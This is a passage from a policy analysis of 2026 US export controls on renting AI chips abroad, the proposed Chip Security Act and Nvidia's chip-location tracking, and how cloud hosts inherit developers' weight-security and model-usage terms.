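Renting 758 H100s at $2 per chip-hour costs about $13 million a year, which is a large contract for a neocloud but a small one for frontier AI. The chips have a combined 16-bit peak of about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, or 3 × 10^17 at 40% utilisation. At that rate, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The cluster threshold in Biden's order was about 130 times the chips' combined 16-bit peak.

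TPP also measures speed, so the length of a rental doesn't count toward the threshold. Renting 758 H100s for a week exceeds it, but renting 700 for five years doesn't, even though the longer rental involves far more computing.

Suppose a Malaysian operator has 200 B200s near Kuala Lumpur and another 200 in Thailand, and rents them all to a software company in Singapore. Each site provides 7.2 million TPP, well below the limit. But if the sites share work and data so that they operate as one, they count as "linked data centers", and the total is 14.4 million. If the Singaporean company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the supplier then needs a licence to send the chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that if the operator instead rented 200 chips to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, it isn't clear whether it would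 have to add them together.

The rule's preamble extends the restriction to any customer that trains, helps to train or provides a model for a restricted company, even if the customer has no Chinese owner. A neocloud may therefore have to ask an Australian AI company, for example, who buys its models. Commerce exempted computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products or videos, if the exporter reports the arrangement. This could benefit ByteDance, which owns TikTok, but the exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

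#### What a chip seller must find out

The rule puts the first duty on the seller, who must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks. Those checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt. This presumption largely removes the defence of ignorance, which usually works against rules that depend on knowledge.

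Even if the sale needs no licence, the seller must still tell the buyer that a later switch to prohibited rentals would require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the Malaysian operator bought its 400 chips for local banks and later rented them to the Shenzhen group, the operator itself would have to apply for a licence. Commerce's rules on goods cover transfers, and it treats the change of use as a "transfer" within Malaysia even though the chips would not have moved. More than any other step, this makes the control on chips work much like a control on renting them.

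The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States because they haven't been exported, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent a thousand B300s in Virginia. The abandoned 2024 draft would have covered that rental, since it applied to foreign customers of American cloud providers. Neither approach covers everything. Commerce chose the one that leaves out data centres in the United States, where it can at least find the owner.

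#### Five more countries and a February deadline

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Commerce considers those countries likely places for chips to be diverted to forbidden buyers. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, the product and the quantity. The exemption helps Amazon and Microsoft compete with local clouds in Malaysia, but it does not let them rent more than 12 million TPP to a restricted company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

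Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. The transition applies to operators providing a "significant volume" of computing power, which the rule does not define, although 12 million TPP is the obvious reading. WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not specify which prohibition such a licence would lift. An operator that has Chinese customers and plans to buy no more American chips might reasonably question what law it would break by serving them without a licence from 18 February. In practice, Commerce threatens to restrict the operator's future supplies.

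### The dispute over Commerce's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but it doesn't expressly mention remote access. Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would fill that gap by letting the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of chips through the cloud. According to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, the House had passed the bill, but it was still pending in the Senate in late November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* reports that Nvidia has warned its customers that the bill could expose both cloud providers and their clients to legal action.

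Commerce had supported the bill. WilmerHale sees this as awkward for the department, which had apparently assumed it needed a new law to do what it has now done without one. The 2009 advice causes a similar difficulty, because if renting out computing power transfers nothing to the customer, it is hard to see why renting it to a Chinese customer would be a transfer.

Commerce's best reply is that it is still regulating the chip. Export law has long let it block the export of an ordinary item to someone who will use it in a missile, without claiming any general power over missile-building. Shipping B300s knowing that a Chinese company will rent them is comparable. This argument works well for new shipments, but it is much weaker for a Malaysian company whose chips arrived lawfully in 2025 and have not moved since, because only the service changes.

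A court might never settle this question. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing over a federal rule, and a company that depends on Nvidia's chips has good reason not to sue the department that licenses those chips. If the Senate passes the bill, the question will matter mainly for conduct before then.

### Was the ban there since 2023?

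The November rule also reinterprets the October 2023 rule. The November preamble states that the older control on chips "for an entity" in China "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the Chinese company receives the chips. On this reading, the older control also covers chips that a Chinese company bought through someone else, and chips in a data centre where a Chinese company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. Commerce advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves.

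The two controls cover different data centres, as a calculation with H100s shows:

| Chips in the data centre | Chips rented to one Chinese company | Share of computing power | Aggregate TPP | Over 50% (2023 rule, as now read) | Over 12 million TPP (2026 rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 12.7 million | No | Yes |

The smaller data centre is below the new threshold, but the seller of its 2024 chips might now have a violation to report. The commentary in the National Law Review mocks this as a discovery of something that had been there all along.

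Commerce has a fair case if a data centre exists for one Chinese tenant. When a company in Johor orders 5,000 chips because ByteDance has signed for all of them, "for an entity" in China is a natural description of the order. The phrase fits far less well when a general cloud's Chinese customers grow from 45% to 55% of its business. Commerce's own conduct also counts against its claim. In May 2025 it treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military use, which would have been strange if it already considered that training illegal above 50%. Companies that read the rule more narrowly had good reason to do so, however a court might interpret it.

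### How much came from rules on AI developers

Very little of the November rule can be traced to the regulation of frontier developers. It applies based on who owns the customer, regardless of whether a model is dangerous or how its developer tests it. A Chinese carmaker that rented 800 H100s to design batteries would trigger the limit on remote access, but an American company that trained a model with 10^27 operations in a foreign data centre would not. The rule's unit of measurement comes from the 2023 chip rule, and its threshold is far too low to have come from the 10^26 operations used in rules for frontier developers.

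The origin of the customer checks is harder to trace, because Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal was partly meant to close the same gap and may have influenced officials. But export rules had their own know-your-customer guidance long before anyone regulated frontier AI, and the proposal's threshold measured total computation, not speed. The similarity is too general to show that the checks came from the proposal.

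The clearest borrowing was the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which reused the 10^26 threshold from Commerce's proposed reporting rule for developers. This control meets the tests for a spillover from developer regulation into trade law, except that nobody ever had to comply with it, and Commerce deleted it in the November rule. The security conditions for data centres had a more mixed origin. Their first version, in October 2024, was mainly meant to keep chips and computing power away from foreign adversaries, though Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the Diffusion Rule in terms that sound like AI safety policy, as offering chips and models to those who accept "safety and security mitigations".

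The January 2026 limits on passing on model weights apply to any model trained on the exported chips, however small, so they aren't another borrowing from the rules for frontier developers, though they may look like one. They are meant to stop Chinese military users from benefiting, through the weights, from computing power they can't rent.

Trade controls could still make a later law on developers easier to apply, because they now give data centres abroad a reason to record how many chips each customer rents and who ultimately owns the customer. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to record much of the same information for AI safety.

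### What sellers are telling neoclouds

Chip sellers reacted within a week or so by telling neoclouds that they would not supply chips if the neoclouds rented any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report based on two unnamed people and cited in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Before the rule, Nvidia had told its customers to keep Chinese companies below about half of their business.

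The sellers' condition is much stricter than the law. A neocloud in Japan that rents 100 of its B300s to a Chinese company provides 5.4 million TPP, less than half the 12 million threshold, so it needs no licence under the remote-access control. The sellers would still refuse to supply it. They probably reason like the banks on the Mexican border. Checking that a neocloud stays below the threshold across linked sites, including its customers' customers, is expensive, and a mistake could violate export law. A ban on all Chinese renters is easy to write and fairly easy to check, and a seller loses little by it while other buyers want the chips.

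Some of the rule's cost shows up in the market for B300 chips. Stan reports that sellers have offered thousands of B300s for resale since the rule took effect, many of them meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and that B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. Cancelled Chinese rentals would explain both. But a month is a short period, and this one began before the rule took effect. Investors were also already doubting whether the AI boom would last, so prices might have fallen somewhat without the rule.

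The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to renegotiate contracts with their customers, and those customers with their own clients, because existing agreements may not give an operator the right to ask who benefits from the computing. That would be flow-down in the usual sense, with contract terms passing from chip seller to data centre to AI company to the buyer of a model. Foreign AI companies that have never applied for an export licence would also have new questions to answer.

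The evidence for the sellers' new terms is thin so far, because the reports by Stan, Singh and the Hindustan Times all rely on CNBC's two sources and none quotes a contract. But the timing and content of the terms closely fit the rule, and the presumption of knowledge gives sellers an obvious motive to adopt them. A law on AI safety would not explain the terms, since the sellers ask only whether the renter is Chinese.

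## Chip makers and the tracking of chips

The November 2026 export rule makes chip sellers ask who will rent their chips, but it gives them no way to tell whether a chip is still in the data centre they sold it to. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check this. Nvidia has started to demand tracking from some foreign customers.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

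Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

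The June text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip sent abroad. This means a reliable way to check whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bill accepts

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation Commerce trusts, confirming that it can account for every chip;
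- signals between the chip and a trusted server that show roughly where the chip is;
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing.

Commerce would choose the method and could vary it by region and company. Amazon could probably sign statements for its data centre in Malaysia, as long as it kept control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. A Malaysian neocloud would more likely have to accept inspections or signals.

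The bill has become weaker since 2025. An earlier version, which Avellar and Grunewald quote, required "mechanisms that implement location verification", which is now only one option. The deadline was originally 180 days. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, which required the checks to be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable"; the June text requires only that they be consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips in time for each visit.

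It isn't yet clear who would have to comply, because the requirement applies to the chip and Commerce has to work out which companies are responsible for it. This matters because Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia currently isn't liable for what happens after a resale unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips. Exporters could be responsible for inspections, but making the chip send a signal would require the designer's help. The bill exempts manufacturers such as TSMC from the tracking duty if they don't design the chips, although Commerce could still demand information from them.

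Several clauses limit what the bill orders. It doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch (to disable a chip remotely), geofencing (to stop a chip working outside an approved area) or physical changes to the hardware. It also doesn't direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers under export law. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and other conditions were met, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

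The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the March version, Commerce would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. CBO also expects private companies' costs to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which a federal mandate counts as expensive. But CBO doesn't count conditions on export licences as mandates, so its estimate for companies includes the cost of answering Commerce's questions but leaves out most of the cost of tracking.

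### The defence bill and its other chip provisions

The Chip Security Act had not passed by 4 December 2026. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the defence bill, and negotiators then had to agree on a single text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). According to Eastland, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the defence bill on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three will probably become law. Eastland's sources described the changes to them as minimal, but the final text was not yet public and could differ from the June version.

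For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. It also has provisions against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies over tighter controls on sales to China, then apply controls to foreign companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but lawmakers have softened it to require American permission instead.

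Nvidia had more success in 2025, when it led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before sellers could offer them to China. Congress dropped the act from that year's defence bill. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, claimed in an exchange with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Huang had just told the committee that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. He said he didn't recall calling the bill "detrimental" a year earlier. The January 2026 rule applied a similar idea when it capped H200 sales to China. Banks's latest bill is the AI Overwatch Act.

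### How a signal can locate a chip

Satellite navigation works badly for this purpose. Its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The usual alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The designer gives each chip a unique secret key, which stays inside the chip, and keeps a matching public key.
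2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that this particular chip answered, and the new number shows that the answer isn't a recording.
5. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.

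Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. If the chip spends part of that time producing the signature, it must be closer than that.

Suppose a server in Singapore tests a chip that should be near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A reply over a perfect connection would take 3 milliseconds, but a real one might take 8. An 8-millisecond reply means the chip must be within 800 km of Singapore. This rules out China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away and a reply from there would need about 20 milliseconds. The chip could still be in Indonesia, but timings from servers in other places would narrow down its location.

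A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip might be in China, or it might be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. An owner can always add delay, for instance by sending traffic on a detour, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. Signals travel more slowly through fibre than through open air, where radio covers about 300 km per millisecond. If an owner could build a direct radio link, a 10-millisecond reply would show only that the chip was at most 1,500 km away.

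Fast private connections are a problem mainly when the regulator sets a long time limit for replies. If Malaysian networks were so slow that Commerce accepted any reply within 25 milliseconds, a chip in Hainan with a direct line to Singapore might pass. Avellar and Grunewald propose putting many landmark servers near high-risk countries, which would allow shorter time limits. They would also register each chip at a particular site. They warn that someone who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements. Stealing a chip's key would be just as damaging, because a computer next to the server could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

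### What tracking costs and what it misses

The method is cheap by the standards of the chip industry. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald estimated that the firmware, the chip's built-in software, would cost less than $1 million. A network of landmark servers would add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That range comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, which estimated 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. It doesn't seem to include the cost of investigating chips that fail the test.

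The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded the same month that signals were also the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so reaching this accuracy would take a very good connection to a nearby server. The method can then show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in Kuala Lumpur it is in.

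The more serious limit is that a chip can respond only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network. Transformer reports that investigators usually trace smuggling to the shipping stage, before the chips can respond. A register of exported chips would help, since a chip that was due in Johor in March and still hadn't responded by May would be suspicious. By then, however, it might already be running in Shenzhen, so tracking would detect this kind of smuggling late and wouldn't prevent it.

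Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways to check a chip's location:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Low | Sellers can forge papers or hide behind shell companies |
| On-site inspection | High | High | Expensive, and owners can stage equipment |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Fairly high | AI can generate fake video |
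| Random recall of chips | High | Fairly high | Embassies would need trained staff and secure storage |
| Signal timing | High | Low | Doesn't cover chips in transit or storage |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and "high" doesn't mean a method is hard to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server builder Super Micro for allegedly smuggling chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

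A random recall would be harder to prepare for, because the owner couldn't know in advance which chips to keep. The Commerce Department would pick serial numbers, and the owner would have a day or two to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy. If a data centre had secretly lost 10% of its chips, a recall of 20 would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one missing chip. A recall can therefore test how reliable a cheaper method, such as signal timing, is without a site visit.

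### Nvidia's steps from optional software to a condition of sale

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring the performance of chips in several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but didn't say whether it would work against smuggling, Infobae reports. The tool went on general release in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

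Customers install an open-source program on their servers, which collects operating data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses this data, along with communication delays, to check whether chips are at authorised sites. Fleet Intelligence also works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but TecnoAndroid writes that it can cryptographically verify the identity of only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, so this limit appears to come more from the software than from the chip.

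In the summer of 2026, Nvidia told foreign cloud providers, which rent out its chips, that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, which relies on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources. Sales staff and regional managers communicated the condition verbally, and it applied only to future deals. Nvidia's published reply neither confirmed nor denied it. That year the company had also more than halved the number of Asian companies approved to buy its AI chips.

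A neocloud with $60 million of revenue from China and $40 million from elsewhere could comply by finding about $22 million of new business outside China or giving up about the same amount in China. The condition allows a large provider much more Chinese business. A neocloud with $1 billion in revenue could still earn $490 million from Chinese customers. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent them about 28,000 H100s for a year, easily enough for a frontier training run.

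On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer. It said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips, about as many as xAI's first cluster in Memphis had. The software is free for customers, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

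### Law, Congress or sales

Congressional pressure is the best explanation for the November announcement. Huang had a closed-door House hearing the next day and a public Senate hearing on 3 December. He had resigned on 12 November, following reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that US prosecutors are investigating for alleged chip smuggling, and returned 11 days later. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push for investigations and tighter controls after the scandal. Nvidia had already had the software for nearly a year. Its announcement gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. The missing start date suggests that Nvidia was preparing for hostile questions, since an urgent security programme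 would normally have one.

Nvidia probably also had the Chip Security Act in mind. The bill was close to final approval, and it refers to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. If Fleet Intelligence is already running in many foreign data centres that day, Commerce may well accept it as the standard method. This would fit Lauren Edelman's finding in employment law that companies can shape a rule's meaning by how they comply. Commerce could also end up relying on the seller of the chips for evidence that customers haven't smuggled them.

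The 51% condition is harder to explain as a gesture to Congress, because Nvidia didn't announce it. Legal risk seems a better explanation. In November Commerce claimed that its 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and Nvidia may have expected that interpretation. But the similar numbers are weak evidence that one came from the other, because Commerce counted computing power while Nvidia counted revenue, and half is an obvious place to set a limit.

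Nvidia's interest in sales best explains the original Fleet Intelligence. A customer with chips in several countries has reason to want one tool that monitors all of them, and Nvidia let customers choose whether to use it. The later conditions cost Nvidia some business. TechRadar quotes a representative of a Singapore-based cloud provider who expected the revenue condition to hurt if Nvidia applied it strictly. But the conditions may also protect Nvidia's access to foreign markets by making a stricter law seem less necessary.

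### The case against tracking

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, and other trade groups called the bill's requirements "burdensome". They asked Congress to review whether the technology worked before requiring it by law. In March 2026 the association objected that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

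Nvidia's announcement has weakened the claim that tracking isn't feasible. But many of the first 100,000 chips probably belong to customers who installed the tool for their own use, so the announcement doesn't show that tracking works against customers who want to deceive it. The association's request for testing still makes sense for those customers.

Tracking might also make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Any software that answers messages from outside carries this risk, although a program that only signs a random number can be small and isolated from the rest of the chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticises an earlier draft of the bill for leaving open what would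 happen if owners faked the signal. The June text partly addresses this by allowing Commerce to require reports of tampering and faked locations.

Nvidia's main objection concerns trust. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, and the company replied that they had no kill switches or backdoors and that adding them would be a bad idea. Transformer points out that timing a signal requires neither. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* likewise argues that owners can prove a chip's location without revealing what they compute. It adds that earlier proposals for kill switches and geofencing failed or became weaker after the industry resisted them.

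A foreign buyer may still worry about what a later software update could do. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to track chips, but warns that a legal mandate would look like US government control over the chips. If enough buyers saw it that way, Huawei could gain customers, although its chips are still well behind Nvidia's. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, may be harder to defend than the method in the bill. A simple timing test reveals a chip's identity and approximate distance, while Fleet Intelligence also sends operating data to an American company.

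The amount of smuggling partly determines how much risk and inconvenience is acceptable. In October 2026 Nvidia said the diversion that authorities and the press had uncovered was insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entering China in three months of 2025. TechRadar reports that B300 hardware selling for about $600,000 elsewhere fetched about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. The difference of about $2.2 million per sale can pay for forged documents and replica servers.

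### Chip duties and the laws on developers

None of these duties seems to derive from the regulation of frontier developers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) says the bill is meant to keep exported chips from the Chinese military. Huizenga links it to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended exploring location checks to keep chips out of "countries of concern". The MATCH Act is also a response to military competition, according to its April text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

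The design of the Chip Security Act supports this reading. It covers chips by their export classification and has no threshold for the size of a training run. It also excludes all chips in the United States, where most of the developers covered by SB 53 do much of their training. A tracking rule that grew out of SB 53 would almost certainly start with those chips. Nvidia's conditions also depend on where its customers are and whom they serve, not on whether they follow a safety framework.

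Some researchers have proposed linking the rules for chips to the rules for developers. A meter inside each chip, one of the mechanisms Ansari assesses, could count the chip's operations to check the training compute that developers report. The chip might also stop working once it had used up an allowance, which would make its designer an enforcer of the compute threshold.

One design, by the compute security researcher James Petrie, would spread about 10,000 small security circuits across a chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Another design would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it would monitor instructions and data. The cheapest option would adapt counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers these the weakest against someone determined to cheat,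 because they were designed to find faults and people can access them through the firmware.

A meter on each chip wouldn't by itself show whether a developer had crossed 10^26 operations. If 30,000 chips share a run of that size equally, each performs about 3.3 × 10^21 operations. If each chip were limited to that number, the developer could spread the run over 60,000 chips, and each would reach only half its limit. The regulator would therefore have to know which chips worked together. It would also need readings from chips in the United States, which the Chip Security Act doesn't cover.

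Metering is also years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Work that started in 2026 would therefore make metering usable between about 2031 and 2034. Location checks are available much sooner, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that they could help monitor a future international agreement on AI. They would show an inspector where a country's declared chips were, but not what the chips were computing.

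Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would come closer to linking the two. Infobae reports that it would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Foster proposed it in response to smuggling, so it would still be a trade control. But a later law could use the same system to refuse licences to developers that broke safety rules, and Nvidia would then have to build the means of enforcing those rules into its chips.

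## Security duties and model bans passed on to cloud hosts

No law on frontier developers sets rules for how Amazon guards its data centres. A developer that keeps its model's weights on Amazon's servers therefore relies on the rental contract to pass on its security duties, a practice called flow-down. Amazon may then ask the same of the contractors who repair its servers. A regulator can still penalise only the developer, which would have to sue Amazon for breach of contract.

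An order requiring a developer to withdraw a model can also lead cloud hosts to drop it. In June 2026 the US government sent such an order only to Anthropic, and within hours Amazon and Microsoft's GitHub had stopped offering two of Anthropic's models.

### Security that only the host can provide

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover how it will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". New York's act lists the same topic. Neither law sets a minimum standard, so a developer could comply by describing modest arrangements with its cloud provider and following them.

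European rules ask for more. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models in its upper tier and also for "the physical infrastructure of the model", which often belongs to someone else. Under the Code of Practice, developers must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The Code then lists measures for unreleased weights, though a developer can substitute others that achieve the same aim. Most of them need the host's help:

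| Measure in the Code | Developer's part | Host's part |
|---|---|---|
| A register of every device and place that holds the weights | List its own copies | Disclose which machines and backups hold them |
| Strong encryption in storage and transit, with keys in secure hardware | Encrypt the files and manage the keys | Supply servers that have the secure hardware |
| Confidential computing, which shields the weights while the model runs | Adapt its software | Supply chips that support it |
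| Limited entry to data centres, with regular inspections | Ask for evidence | Guard and search the building |
| Background checks on anyone who might get access to the weights | Check its own staff | Check its technicians and contractors |

Suppose a disk holding part of a model fails in a rented server, and one of the host's technicians removes it. If the developer encrypted the weights and the key is in a separate secure chip, a thief can't read them from the disk. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and without confidential computing, someone with enough access to the machine could copy them from its memory. The developer can reduce the risk from stolen disks mostly by itself, but to protect weights in memory it depends on the host's hardware and on whom the host lets into the building.

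The developer also needs the host to tell it about break-ins. Signatories to the Code have five days to report a serious theft of weights to the EU's AI Office. California counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so its 15-day reporting deadline would seldom apply to thefts. A developer can't report a theft it doesn't know about, which is a good reason to include a deadline in the contract for the host to report break-ins.

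RAND, an American research organisation, produced the most widely used scale for this kind of security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals who try many targets and spend little on each. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 should withstand those states' top-priority operations. RAND describes an SL5 attacker as roughly 1,000 skilled people with several years and up to $1 billion, which is about seven times the cost of renting the computing power for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

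The usual division of security work between cloud provider and customer corresponds to about SL2 on this scale. Heim and colleagues thought that division too weak against state-backed hackers. The Code's minimum list of attackers corresponds more closely to SL3. If both comparisons are right, a developer that signed the Code and rents its machines needs more from its host than the standard service. The top levels depend even more on the host, because they involve searching for tampered hardware and isolating the machines that hold the weights. RAND did not think any company could reach SL5 without help from a government.

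The contracts that would show which security level a cloud provider has promised are not public. Cloud providers publish certificates for their general security, including guards and staff vetting, but they held such certificates long before anyone regulated frontier developers, so these measures are poor evidence that developers' duties have been passed on. A clause about storing model weights, dated after SB 53 or the Code, would be much better evidence, but any such clause is probably in a confidential annex. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have set security conditions for some data centres directly rather than through contracts.

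### Terms that follow the model to the customer

Companies publish much more about the terms that developers pass on to model users through cloud providers. Anthropic classes its Fable and Mythos models as "Covered Models" and says the policies for them "follow the model", including onto other companies' clouds. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, tells its customers that the extra rules on data retention, safety review and access apply to these models "wherever they're offered".

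When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it insisted on keeping customers' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse. For Fable, this rule overrode the arrangements many businesses had under which Anthropic kept nothing, even if they reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. GitHub, Microsoft's service for software developers, left the model switched off by default for companies (GitHub, 2026). Administrators who switched it on acknowledged the 30-day rule by doing so.

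Google went further and wrote its own contract, the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which amends a customer's existing Google Cloud agreement. It also applies to resellers, so a chain of contracts can run from Anthropic through Google and a reseller to a bank. The addendum covers every version of Mythos and Fable, certain cybersecurity uses of other Claude models, and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Software checks logged prompts for abuse, and Google's employees may read flagged prompts and question the customer. A customer who doesn't fix the problem can lose access to Google Cloud services. Google Cloud warns that customers may be unable to opt out of logging for some features.

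Unlike a cloud provider that only rents out machines, one that sells access to a model can see users' prompts, and under these terms it sometimes reads them. Google has in effect become both record-keeper and enforcer, two of the roles Heim and colleagues described, for people who use its rivals' models on its cloud.

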